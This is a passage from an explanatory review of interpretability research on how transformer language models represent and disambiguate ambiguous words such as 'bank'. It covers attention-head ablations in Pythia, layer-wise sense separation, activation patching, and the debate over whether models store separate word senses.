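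This timing is suggestive, but a model learns many things at once early in training. And a head might attend to "marinated" just because it comes right before "lamb". So Rivière and Trott ran three more tests.

The first test compared each head's attention to the clue with its attention to preceding words in general. Heads (3,1) and (3,2) both gave the clue extra attention at some points in training, but only (3,2) still did so at the end. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed this test.

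When the clue was moved away from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,1) in Pythia-14M still attended to "friendly", but head (3,2) attended mainly to "of". Several heads in Pythia-410M continued to attend to the clue, including some in layers 1, 6 and 24.

Although head (3,2) gave "friendly" little weight, it may still have received some of the clue by attending to "of". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines Qwen2.5-1.5B, suggests that a chain of heads, each attending one token back, can pass on information from more distant words. One earlier layer could have copied the clue from "friendly" into "sort", and another could have copied it from "sort" into "of".

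The last test changed the clue's part of speech. In "He swung the bat", the verb shows which "bat" is meant, and in "The pond was drained", the noun shows which sense of "drained" is meant. In Pythia-14M, the heads that attended to verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to nouns, and neither group overlapped much with the original candidates. Pythia-410M had a few heads that attended to the clue in every case, such as (1,14) and (4,7).

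The smaller model therefore seems to have heads for particular arrangements of words, while a few heads in the larger one attend to the clue more flexibly. Which head is strongest also depends on chance. Rivière and Trott repeated the search on nine more versions of Pythia-14M, each trained from different random starting weights. R² and attention to the clue rose at about the same training steps in every version, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the rest.

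### Disabling the heads

A head can attend to the clue without affecting the word's sense. To test for an effect, Rivière and Trott set the query and key matrices of the candidate heads to zero and measured R² again. In a second version, they instead reset the matrices to their values from the first step of training.

This makes a head's attention weights independent of what the words are, but the head still adds information to the vector. In the toy example, all the scores would become zero, so each of the three tokens would get a weight of 1/3. "Muddy" would then add 0.5 to the river value of "bank" instead of 0.9, giving (1.0, 0.8, 0.9), with river still slightly ahead of finance. In a longer sentence, "muddy" would get a smaller weight.

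For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, disabling the candidate heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling the comparison heads, which is about a fifth of the intact model's R². When they restored the early values, the difference was 0.05, or about a third. These figures are averages over training, measured at the model's best layer. Disabling (3,1) did more damage early in training, and disabling (3,2) did more damage later.

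In Pythia-410M, disabling the six heads that had attended to the clue most consistently across all the tests lowered R² by only 0.001 more than disabling the comparison heads, averaged over all layers. The effect was strongest in the first half of the model and absent in the best layer, which was the last one.

The candidate heads clearly contribute to disambiguation in Pythia-14M. In Pythia-410M, the same kind of experiment shows that the final result hardly depends on the heads it targeted.

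### Redundant heads or general-purpose heads?

Redundancy may explain the weak effect in Pythia-410M. The model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in Pythia-14M, so other heads may do the same work. The vector for "marinated" also stays available at every later layer. If a head in layer 1 fails to bring the clue to "lamb", a head in layer 10 can still do it, which would explain why the damage appeared in the early layers and disappeared by the end.

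Results from other tasks make this plausible. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed many heads from a model without making it worse, although some specialised heads were essential. A task may also be spread over several heads, with no single head doing it alone. On their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers list how much this happens and why models attend where they do as open problems.

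The choice of heads may also have contributed. Rivière and Trott picked the heads that worked best with moved clues and different parts of speech, but measured the damage on the original sentences, where the clue always comes right before the noun. They note that other heads may matter more when the clue is in that position.

Rivière and Trott acknowledge that the heads may not be specific to ambiguous words. "Marinated" is useful context for "pork" too, even though "pork" has no animal sense to rule out. They did not test phrases such as "marinated pork". If a head attends to "marinated" as strongly from "pork" as from "lamb", there is little reason to call it a disambiguation head.

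Some of their results support the general explanation. They also checked when the versions of Pythia-14M learned to prefer a normal phrase such as "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". This preference improved in jumps at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicted R² better than the amount of training did. The models may have been learning how adjectives relate to nouns, and better separation of senses may have been one result.

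This doesn't explain the heads in Pythia-410M that also followed verbs and more distant clues, but those heads might attend more to informative words in general. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 800 words influenced a model's answers to a set of questions. Words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", had more influence than vague ones such as "he". In Llama 3.2-1B, the more informative words also tended to be a stronger match for the directions that heads use for their keys and values. A head that responds more to informative words would attend to "friendly" over "sort" and "of", whatever noun came next.

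Cho and colleagues also compared each word's vectors across the same 128 sentence templates. The vectors of less informative words changed more from sentence to sentence. Attention therefore adjusts the vectors of ordinary words all the time, and "bank" may be a particularly visible case.

Head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B illustrates what a general-purpose head might look like. Cho and colleagues split each head's combined query and key matrices into pairs of directions. A pair raises the attention score when the attending token lies along one direction and the attended token lies along the other. In this head, one pair links words about festivals to words for holidays and seasonal events. When "Halloween" comes before "pumpkin", "pumpkin" attends to it, and the head copies Halloween-related information into "pumpkin". Removing that pair weakened the attention.

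A pumpkin at Halloween is still a pumpkin, so the Halloween context changes the word's associations more than its dictionary sense. Another pair of directions in the same head responds to places. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that if one head has several functions, ablating it can show that it is important without showing what it does.

The general explanation seems more likely, and it is compatible with redundancy. A model could have many heads that bring context to words of all kinds, with enough overlap that losing a few makes little difference. To test the two ideas separately, researchers could compare "lamb" with "pork" to see whether the heads respond to ambiguity, and disable larger and larger groups of heads to see how many can substitute for one another.

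### Larger models

Research on word senses in larger models has mostly studied whole layers instead of individual heads. For example, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) copied and ablated activations layer by layer in models with up to 32 billion parameters (*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*).

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, tested attention to the clue more directly, mainly in Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google. They had noticed that Gemini, a larger Google model, could interpret "bank" as a riverbank in one reply and a financial institution in the next. Each of their prompts contained a clue, an ambiguous word and a question. In one, the speaker has a fishing rod and notices a bank, and the model has to say whether the bank is a geographical feature. They made the task harder by adding unrelated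 sentences. A second version of each prompt asked about the other sense, and the model had to answer both correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Setting all attention to the clue to zero, five layers at a time, lowered accuracy when done in the early layers but had almost no effect beyond the middle of the model. By then, the model had apparently already drawn the relevant information from the clue. But this also kept the words of the question from attending to the clue, so it doesn't show that the information travelled through the vector for "bank".

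In another experiment that supports that route, Lepori and colleagues took the ambiguous word's vector from a prompt without the unrelated sentences and inserted it into the harder prompt that included them. The model then answered more questions correctly. They counted an insertion as successful if it worked at any layer they tried, which inflates the result, but adding random noise, scored by a similar rule, helped much less.

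They attribute the errors to timing. The question's words take information from "bank" mainly in the middle layers. If the vector for "bank" doesn't reflect the mention of the fishing rod by then, a correction in a later layer comes too late to affect the answer. In line with this, copying the ambiguous word's vector from a later layer into an earlier one also improved accuracy, even when they kept the copied vector fixed through the layers in between so that it received no extra processing.

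## At what depth does a model separate the senses?

In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-9B-it had apparently extracted the relevant information from the clue by the middle layers. If other models work the same way, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about fishing should differ clearly by those layers from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about mortgages. Researchers can check this by measuring the cosine distance between the two vectors at every layer. The results depend on the model and on what the researchers compare the distance with.

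### Context-specific vectors

Earlier work suggested that a word's vector depends more on its context in deeper layers. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested this in BERT, the 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network that isn't a transformer. He took vectors for the same word from many sentences and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. An average of 1 would mean that a layer gives the word the same vector in every sentence.

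The raw average can mislead, because the vectors of different words also tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If, for example, random words averaged 0.99 and uses of "bank" averaged 0.95, two uses of "bank" would be less alike, on average, than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words at each layer. The adjusted similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer.

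However, a vector can depend on context without sorting a word's uses by sense. The words whose vectors changed most from sentence to sentence included "the", "of" and "to", which have little ambiguity but occur in all kinds of text. To find where the senses separate, one has to check whether the vectors for two uses of a word are further apart when the senses differ than when they are the same.

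### The best layer differs between models

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, made this comparison in 21 models. They had one language model write English sentences and another write Chinese ones, ten for each of a homonym's two senses, and linguists checked them. Some Chinese homonyms exist because the simplified script merged different spellings. For example, 台风 can mean "typhoon" or "stage manners".

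They measured the angle between each pair of vectors in degrees. Leaving out a correction for the similarity of random words, their score is

D = average angle between uses with different senses − average angle between uses with the same sense

If uses with different senses are 55 degrees apart on average and uses with the same sense are 40 degrees apart, D is 15. A score of zero means that the layer doesn't separate the senses at all, however much the vectors vary. These are the best layers for some of the models, with the scores in brackets:

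| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 (25.3) | 15 of 24 (6.8) |
| GPT-2 small | 9 of 12 (9.6) | 6 of 12 (1.9) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 (15.8) | 29 of 48 (2.5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 (16.9) | 23 of 28 (6.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 (16.9) | 24 of 32 (6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 (14.0) | 10 of 28 (6.9) |

The best depth varies between models. For English, the Llama models separate the senses most clearly about a fifth of the way through, while GPT-2 XL does so in its last layer. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Llama-2 in which information about word meaning also peaked early, around layers 6 to 8 of 32. The scores for Chinese are much lower, probably because most of these models were trained mainly on English text. Where the scores are low and change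 little between layers, as in GPT-2, the exact position of the best layer means little.

Larger models did not always separate senses better. DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with 434 million parameters, separated English senses better than Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the causal models. Part of this advantage may come from test sentences in which a clue follows the homonym, because DeBERTa, unlike Llama, can use that clue to adjust the homonym's vector.

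Half of the homonyms had senses in different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action. The models generally separated these senses better than senses that share a part of speech. In almost every model, this difference was largest for English in layers before the one that separated the senses best. Some of the early separation may therefore reflect whether a word is a noun or a verb rather than which of two unrelated meanings it has.

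In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) kept the part of speech constant. They collected 812 pairs of short sentences with 102 ambiguous Spanish nouns, such as "aceite" in "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil), and had native speakers rate how related the two uses were. Because the clue to the noun's meaning comes after it in these sentences, they could test only bidirectional models.

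In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers, cosine distance at layer 6 best predicted whether two uses of a word had the same sense. Distance at layer 12 best predicted people's ratings of how related the uses were (R² = 0.36), although layer 7 did almost as well (0.35). So even with the same model and sentences, the best layer can depend on whether the task is to decide if two senses match or to estimate how related they are.

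R² rose until the middle layers, then stayed roughly level in models based on BERT and RoBERTa but fell in those based on ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. English models showed a similar but weaker contrast.

None of the 12 models matched people. Whether two uses had the same sense predicted the ratings far better (R² = 0.61) than BETO's distances did. All the models, like the English ones Trott and Bergen tested, made different senses look too related and uses of the same sense too unrelated. Rivière and colleagues suggest that a word's starting vector may mix its senses, and that traces of the unwanted sense may persist in later layers.

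### Do the senses move closer together again?

Scott and colleagues compared distances with predictions in three causal models: GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms and 86 to 94 with polysemes such as "mouse". The average distances between the two uses of a homonym were as follows (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

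| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partway back together, although in Qwen the distance rose again at the very end. Polysemes followed the same pattern.

The next-token predictions, by contrast, diverged more in later layers. Scott and colleagues applied the logit lens at the ambiguous word and measured the KL divergence between the predictions in the two sentences. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late layers. Some values in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the values from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The median rank rose from 0.14 to 0.46 to 0.82 in Llama, and from 0.14 to 0.53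 to 0.89 in Qwen. They conclude that a model still distinguishes the senses in its late layers, but that cosine distance increasingly fails to detect the difference.

Ma and colleagues provide some independent support for the result for Llama and Qwen. They also found that separation in these families peaks and then declines, using a score that accounts for both random words and uses with the same sense. But "middle" is a loose label. In Llama-3.2-3B, which both groups tested, Ma and colleagues found the peak at layer 6, which Scott and colleagues count as early. Scott and colleagues set the boundaries of their layer groups after looking at their first results, so the groups describe the curves but are not an independent test of where the peak lies.

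### Sentences whose clue comes too late

In one example, Scott and colleagues pair "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". All three models are causal, so "river" and "deposit" come too late to affect the vectors for "bank". The two vectors will still differ, because the preceding words differ and "bank" is the second word in one sentence and the seventh in the other. "Go to the bank" suggests a lender, but the only word before "bank" in the first sentence is "The", which doesn't suggest a river.

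The problem is clearer in other pairs on their list. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen", and "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing" are identical up to and including "cast". For both pairs, the distance and the KL divergence at the ambiguous word must therefore be zero at every layer.

Yet Scott and colleagues required the predictions to differ by a KL divergence of more than 0.5, and they list both pairs as passing their checks for all three models. They may have compared the predictions at another position, such as the end of the sentence, and then measured distances at the word itself. If not, they didn't take their measurements where they say they did.

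If they measured at the word itself, identical pairs could not have produced the rise and fall, because the distance between them would be zero at every layer. Pairs like the two "bank" sentences are a bigger problem, because they add distances that have little to do with the intended senses. Some pairs put the clue first, such as "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall". Repeating the analysis with only these pairs would show how much of the pattern reflects word senses.

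Scott and colleagues checked whether word order alone could explain the distances in Llama-3.2-3B by comparing the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle layers and 0.19 in the late layers, well below those for homonyms.

This makes word order an unlikely explanation, but a simpler one could be the difference in surrounding words. The reordered sentences contain nearly the same words, whereas the sentences with homonyms usually contain different ones, which could also change the vector of an unambiguous word such as "pork". A better control would compare two uses of "bank" that both mean a riverbank but follow different words, as Ma and colleagues' score does. The control distances also peak in the middle layers, so a peak there needn't be a sign of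 disambiguation.

### Similar directions, different predictions

Scott and colleagues' main idea, that two vectors can be close in angle and still lead to different predictions, is certainly possible. Suppose that a vector has three values: one that is large in every context, one for finance and one for rivers. In a middle layer, the two uses of "bank" might be

lender: (2, 1, 0)

riverside: (2, 0, 1)

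The cosine of the angle between them is 4/5, so their distance is 0.2. Now suppose that later layers raise the shared value from 2 to 10 and change nothing else:

lender: (10, 1, 0)

riverside: (10, 0, 1)

The cosine is now 100/101, and the distance has fallen to 0.01. Suppose the model chooses between two next words, scoring "loan" as 3 × finance and "mud" as 3 × river, without the rescaling that real models apply first. The lender vector gives scores of 3 and 0, so "loan" gets a probability of 0.95. The riverside vector gives "mud" the same probability. The KL divergence between these predictions is 2.7, the same as in the middle layer. The distance between the vectors is twenty times smaller only because of a value that doesn't affect the choice of word.

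Something like this happens in real models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calculated how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity between random tokens in the transformers BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of the similarity. Similarities recalculated without those three explained only 23% of the variation in the original values. Yet setting such a dimension to zero hardly changed GPT-2's predictions. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

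A simple correction is to standardize each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The correction prevents a few dimensions with unusually large values from dominating the cosine. Without it, the late layers had often seemed to lose information about meaning. With it, the late layers of all four models matched people's judgments of word similarity about as well as the middle layers, or better. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the dominant dimensions and found that the results depended heavily on them. They tested pairs of different words, not senses of one word, but dominant dimensions could also explain a fall in the distance between senses in late layers.

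Scott and colleagues used raw cosine distances. They argue that the similarity of random words can't explain their result, because other research found random words most similar in the middle layers of causal models, where their own study found the senses furthest apart. But this argument doesn't fit GPT-2, whose vectors are most alike in the final layer. Timkey and van Schijndel's figures put random tokens in GPT-2 about 0.36 apart at layer 11 and 0.12 apart at layer 12. The average distance of 0.17 between two uses of the same word in the late layers isn't small by comparison, so GPT-2 may not be bringing the senses back together.

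The rise in KL divergence should be read with the same caution, because KL divergence depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. If both late vectors in the example double in length, to (20, 2, 0) and (20, 0, 2), the angle stays the same but the KL divergence rises from 2.7 to 6.0. Vectors usually get longer as layers add to them. Models normally offset this growth by rescaling the vector before applying the output matrix, but Scott and colleagues describe only multiplying by that matrix.

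If they left out the rescaling, the KL divergence could rise with depth even if the two senses became no more distinct. The size of the values makes this plausible. The KL divergence would be 16.5 if, for example, the model was almost certain of one next token in the first sentence and gave that token a probability of about one in 15 million in the second. GPT-2 should not be that certain of what follows "bank". In Llama, some late predictions were so close to certainty that the KL divergence became infinite.

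Scott and colleagues also report the cosine distance between the two sets of scores, which doesn't depend on the vectors' length. In GPT-2 it kept rising to the end, as expected from their account. In Llama it rose from 0.51 to 0.65 and then fell to 0.55, and in Qwen it also peaked in the middle. Cosine distance between scores has weaknesses too, but these results make the KL divergences less solid evidence that the two larger models' predictions differ most at the end.

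### Copying and removing vectors

To test whether the late vectors matter, Scott and colleagues patched the ambiguous word's vector from sentence A into sentence B, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for sentence A. The approximate average overlap for homonyms was:

| Layers patched | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
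| Early | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Late | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The paper's text illustrates this experiment with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical through the word "bank", so copying its vector from one to the other would change nothing. But the list of sentences for this experiment has a different pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", in which the clue comes before "bank". The patching experiment therefore seems to avoid the worst problem with the distance measurements, at least for "bank". Many of its other pairs use the same word as a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, such as "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight". For these, a patch could change the predictions by carrying over grammar alone.

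The high overlap in the late layers follows almost entirely from the way a transformer works. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token prediction only from the vector at the current position. If one copies that vector from sentence A into sentence B, the prediction must be the one for sentence A. The same would happen with "pork" or any other word. Patching a layer or two earlier leaves the rest of sentence B little opportunity to change the prediction.

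This reasoning assumes that Scott and colleagues read the predictions at the patched word. The results support the assumption, because a patch at the last layer can't affect predictions at any other position. The figures for the late layers therefore confirm that the vector determines the prediction, but not that it contains a word sense.

The early and middle layers are more informative. The researchers had chosen pairs whose normal predictions overlapped by less than 0.4, so the early patches did little or nothing. The model could still use the clue in sentence B to overwrite the copied vector. By the middle layers, copying the word's vector carried over most of the top predictions, although many layers remained. Much of the relevant context had apparently reached the word by then, which agrees with what Lepori and colleagues found in Gemma.

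A more demanding experiment would patch the vector for "bank" from one sentence into another and read the predictions several words later, using pairs such as "She fished from the bank and then" and "She borrowed from the bank and then". The patched vector could affect those predictions only through attention, so patching in the late layers would no longer succeed automatically. Patching between sentences that use the same sense of "bank" would show how much of the effect comes from other differences between the sentences.

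Scott and colleagues also set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time and measured how much the differences between the two uses shrank. In GPT-2, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance, but zeroing a late one removed only about a tenth. In Qwen, zeroing removed nearly all of the distance up to about layer 30 of 64, after which the effect dropped steeply. In Llama, zeroing never reduced the distance by more than about 14%, but it reduced the KL divergence by at least 95% whichever layer they zeroed.

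Scott and colleagues take this as a sign that different models rely on different layers. But the residual stream holds everything a model has computed for a token, including which token it is. Setting it to zero removes far more than what one layer adds, so a large loss doesn't show that the layer itself was disambiguating the word. Llama's odd result might also reflect vector length. If the change made later vectors shorter but left their directions much the same, the KL divergence would fall while the distance stayed the same. The researchers found no explanation in the models' designs and did not test the differences between models statistically.

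### When a model's answers don't match its vectors

Scott and colleagues offer their account as an explanation for an earlier puzzle. Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Disambiguation*, gave three chat models 236 pairs of sentences, most of them containing a polyseme, and asked how similar the word's meaning was in each pair on a scale from 1 to 100. They then compared the models' ratings with people's ratings and with the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors in the last layer. The correlations were:

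| | Model's and people's ratings | Vectors and people's ratings | Vectors and model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The models' answers agreed moderately well with people's, but the similarity of the models' vectors was almost useless for predicting either. Averaging the last four layers didn't help. A general tendency of vectors to point the same way can't fully explain this, because random tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 in Gemma but only 0.14 in Mistral, and vector similarity was a poor predictor in both.

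The way Capone and colleagues obtained the vectors may have contributed. The models are causal, so the vector for a word in the first sentence can't reflect anything in the second. The researchers therefore had each model repeat both sentences before answering, and took the vectors from the repetition. But while a model is copying a sentence, its last-layer vector for "bank" is used to predict the next word of that sentence. Two uses with the same sense could then have very different vectors just because different words follow them. This would fit Scott and colleagues' view that late vectors mainly serve to predict the next word, but it could happen without the senses moving closer together.

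How well a model's vectors match its behaviour also depends on the task. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight chat models on a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The models' responses reflected the similarity of their internal vectors much better when they had to choose words by similarity than when they had to free-associate. The experiment tested relations between different words, not between senses of the same word, but it suggests that a weak correlation on one task doesn't make a model's vectors a poor guide to its behaviour in general.

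Capone and colleagues examined only the last four layers. If Scott and colleagues' explanation is right, the models' ratings should agree better with vectors from the middle layers, and repeating the comparison at every layer would test this.

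## Does a model store each sense separately?

A transformer's embedding table has only one row for "bank", but the model could still represent the word's senses separately, either as distinct groups among the vectors its layers compute or as neurons that respond to only one sense. Researchers have found some of each, but the groups for related senses overlap, and neurons devoted to one sense are rare.

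### Groups of similar uses

Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Shades of meaning*, studied how the last layer of BERT-large arranges the uses of a word. They took 641 English words from earlier psychology experiments and collected about 2.6 million passages of roughly 100 words containing them. For each word, they averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of uses. The uses of both homonyms and polysemes were more spread out than those of words with one meaning.

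A word's uses can be spread widely without being grouped by sense, as Ethayarajh's results for "the" and "of" illustrate. Cevoli and colleagues therefore looked more closely at one homonym, "bark", and one polyseme, "shade", in 500 passages each. They ran the passages through Google Translate and labelled each use by the Italian word in the translation. Italian uses "corteccia" for the bark of a tree, for example, and other words for the bark of a dog. This method gave two senses for "bark" and 14 for "shade", and three English speakers checked the labels.

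The average cosine similarities between uses were:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| bark | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| shade | 0.55 | 0.51 |

On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, "bark" formed two groups with few links between them, while the groups for "shade" overlapped. A classifier trained on half of the passages matched the speakers' sense labels in the other half 98% of the time for "bark" and 84% of the time for "shade". The 84% is impressive for 14 possible senses, but those included "a little" and "to protect from the sun", so grammar alone would separate some of them.

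The gap between 0.57 and 0.49 is small for a word whose senses are so easy to tell apart. Much of BERT's representation of "bark" is evidently the same for dogs and trees, but the rest differs enough for a classifier to distinguish the two senses.

Two words are too few to establish a general difference between homonyms and polysemes, but Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) provide broader support in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*. They asked people to arrange the WordNet senses of a word in two dimensions, placing related senses close together. The distances people chose correlated with the distances between the same senses in BERT.

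A word's vectors can form separate groups even if the model doesn't store each sense separately. Any model that mixes context into a word's vector is likely to produce two groups for "bark", because passages about dogs contain different words from passages about trees. Even "pork" might split into one group for farming reports and another for recipes, though it means the same thing in both.

### Do words have stored senses at all?

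Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people store ambiguous words. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, asks which of their theories a transformer resembles. According to sense enumeration, every sense has its own entry, so "mouse" has at least two, just like "bank". According to core representation theories, a polyseme has one stored meaning, which context modifies. Meaning continuity theories treat the uses of a word as points in a continuous space. A homonym occupies separate places in that space, while a polyseme covers a whole region and has no fixed number of senses.

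According to a more radical view, called meaning eliminativism, words have no stored meanings, and people interpret a word using their memories of its past uses and their general knowledge. Transformers might seem to support this view, since they learn from past uses of words and adapt every word's representation to its context.

Grindrod argues that models don't store each sense separately. His argument assumes that transformers interpret text, or can at least model a system that does, and that the interpretation lies in the vectors their layers produce. These layers take a fixed starting vector for each word. If that vector already carries meaning, the word does have a stored meaning. In BERT-base, the starting vectors closest to that of "horse" include those of "horses", "dog" and "cattle", which suggests that starting vectors carry meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod drew the same conclusion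 from groups of related words they found in RoBERTa.

But the model stores only one such vector per word. Its layers then alter that vector according to the context, and the result can fall anywhere in a continuous space. Grindrod concludes that a transformer combines a core representation of each word with meanings that vary continuously.

He admits that this account works better for polysemes than for homonyms. A single core meaning for "mouse" is plausible because the device resembles the animal, but it is hard to see what the core meaning of "bank" could be. Critics of sense enumeration complain that it treats polysemes as homonyms, and a transformer seems to make the opposite mistake of treating homonyms as polysemes.

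Grindrod's example is "rock". The words nearest to its starting vector in BERT-base include "stone" (cosine similarity 0.46) and "boulder" (0.34), but also "pop" (0.37) and "punk" (0.34). We would expect this if the vector were a mixture of the word's senses, like the mixtures Arora and colleagues found in older word vectors. These neighbors are more direct evidence for mixtures in transformers than the groups in RoBERTa, though they concern only one word.

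The starting vector might also indicate that a word is ambiguous. Grindrod cites Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector alone whether the word had more than one kind of meaning, such as food and organization for "apple". The classifier was highly accurate, but it used static vectors, so the result may not hold for a transformer's starting vectors.

### Evidence for separate senses in people

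The strongest evidence against a purely continuous theory comes from an experiment on people. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, showed 180 students pairs of sentences and asked them to decide as quickly as possible whether each sentence made sense. After "They liked the marinated lamb", a student might see "They liked the roasted lamb", which uses the same sense of "lamb", or "They liked the friendly lamb", which uses a different one.

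If people store a list of senses, only a change of sense should slow them down, whereas if meaning is purely continuous, only the distance between two uses of a word should matter. Trott and Bergen used BERT to measure that distance and had students judge pairs of sentences containing the same word. When the word kept its sense, students judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time, and their correct answers took 1,068 milliseconds on average. When the sense changed, accuracy fell to 79.9% and the average time rose to 1,159 milliseconds. Change of sense and BERT distance each affected speed after allowing for the other, and change of sense also affected accuracy after allowing for distance.

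Trott and Bergen therefore propose a hybrid theory, in which people have a continuous space of meanings but also sort uses into senses. These senses distort the space. In one version, each use moves toward the average of its sense, so "marinated lamb" and "roasted lamb" move closer together and further from "friendly lamb". In another, all the uses of a sense merge into a single point.

This conclusion relies on BERT's distances being a good measure of how different two uses are, but they are only a rough one, correlating moderately (0.58) with people's ratings. If BERT misses part of a continuous difference between "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the same-or-different label will account for some of that part, and a purely continuous theory could still be right. Trott and Bergen repeated their main analyses with ELMo, but ELMo's distances have similar biases. Even if people do have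 separate senses, a language model might process ambiguous words without them.

The embedding table has one row per token by design, so it can't list senses separately, whatever the model learns. The lack of separate entries there doesn't show that the model lacks separate senses. If a model does store separate senses, they must be in the weights of its layers. Grindrod deliberately leaves the MLP layers out of his account, although they are an obvious place to look.

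The design of these layers would allow a model to store each sense separately. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) points out that functions such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, behave almost like a switch when the input is large and change gradually when it is near zero. A network can therefore learn both all-or-nothing and graded distinctions. Boleda calls a network's behaviour "near-discrete" if a small part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, plays a causal role in processing a single piece of linguistic information in a way that people can interpret.

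Most known examples involve grammar. In a translation model older than transformers, Bau and colleagues altered the value of one neuron, and the Spanish translation of "The interested parties" changed from "Las partes interesadas" to "Los partidos interesados". The neuron controlled grammatical gender, but the masculine noun refers only to political parties, so the sense of "party" changed too. Boleda considers word meaning one of the less discrete areas of language, so neurons that respond to a single sense may be less common than neurons for gender or tense.

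### Same word or same meaning?

Ait Hou and Hwa looked for such neurons in the MLP layers of nine transformers, from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to Llama-2-70B. They chose 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from text in which people had labelled each word with its WordNet sense. For each word, they picked two senses that are far apart in WordNet and used 5 to 15 sentences for each.

They first asked whether two uses activate similar neurons because they share a word or because they share a meaning. To separate the two, they compared four kinds of sentence pairs, for example:

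| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" (riverside) and "shore" | "bank" (lender) and "pumpkin" |

For each pair, they took the activations of all the neurons in a layer at the two words and calculated their cosine similarity. On average, pairs with the same word and different meanings were more alike than pairs with different words and the same meaning. This was true of all nine models. They expressed the difference as a lexical contribution ratio:

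R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In Llama-2-70B, averaged over its layers, the two similarities in the numerator were 0.117 and 0.076, a difference of 0.041. The ratio was 0.45, which implies that the denominator was about 0.091:

R ≈ 0.041 / 0.091 ≈ 0.45

The ratio is easy to misread as the share of the similarity that comes from the word form. Suppose that sharing a word adds F to the similarity, that sharing a meaning adds M, and that sharing both adds F + M. The ratio is then

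R = (F − M) / (F + M)

A ratio of 0 means that word form and meaning matter equally, and a ratio of 1 that only word form matters. For Llama-2-70B, F is about 0.066 and M about 0.025, so word form contributes nearly three-quarters of the total. This assumes that the two effects simply add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from that assumption of less than 0.04 in every model, but even a somewhat smaller departure would matter for Llama-2-70B, where the whole range is only 0.09.

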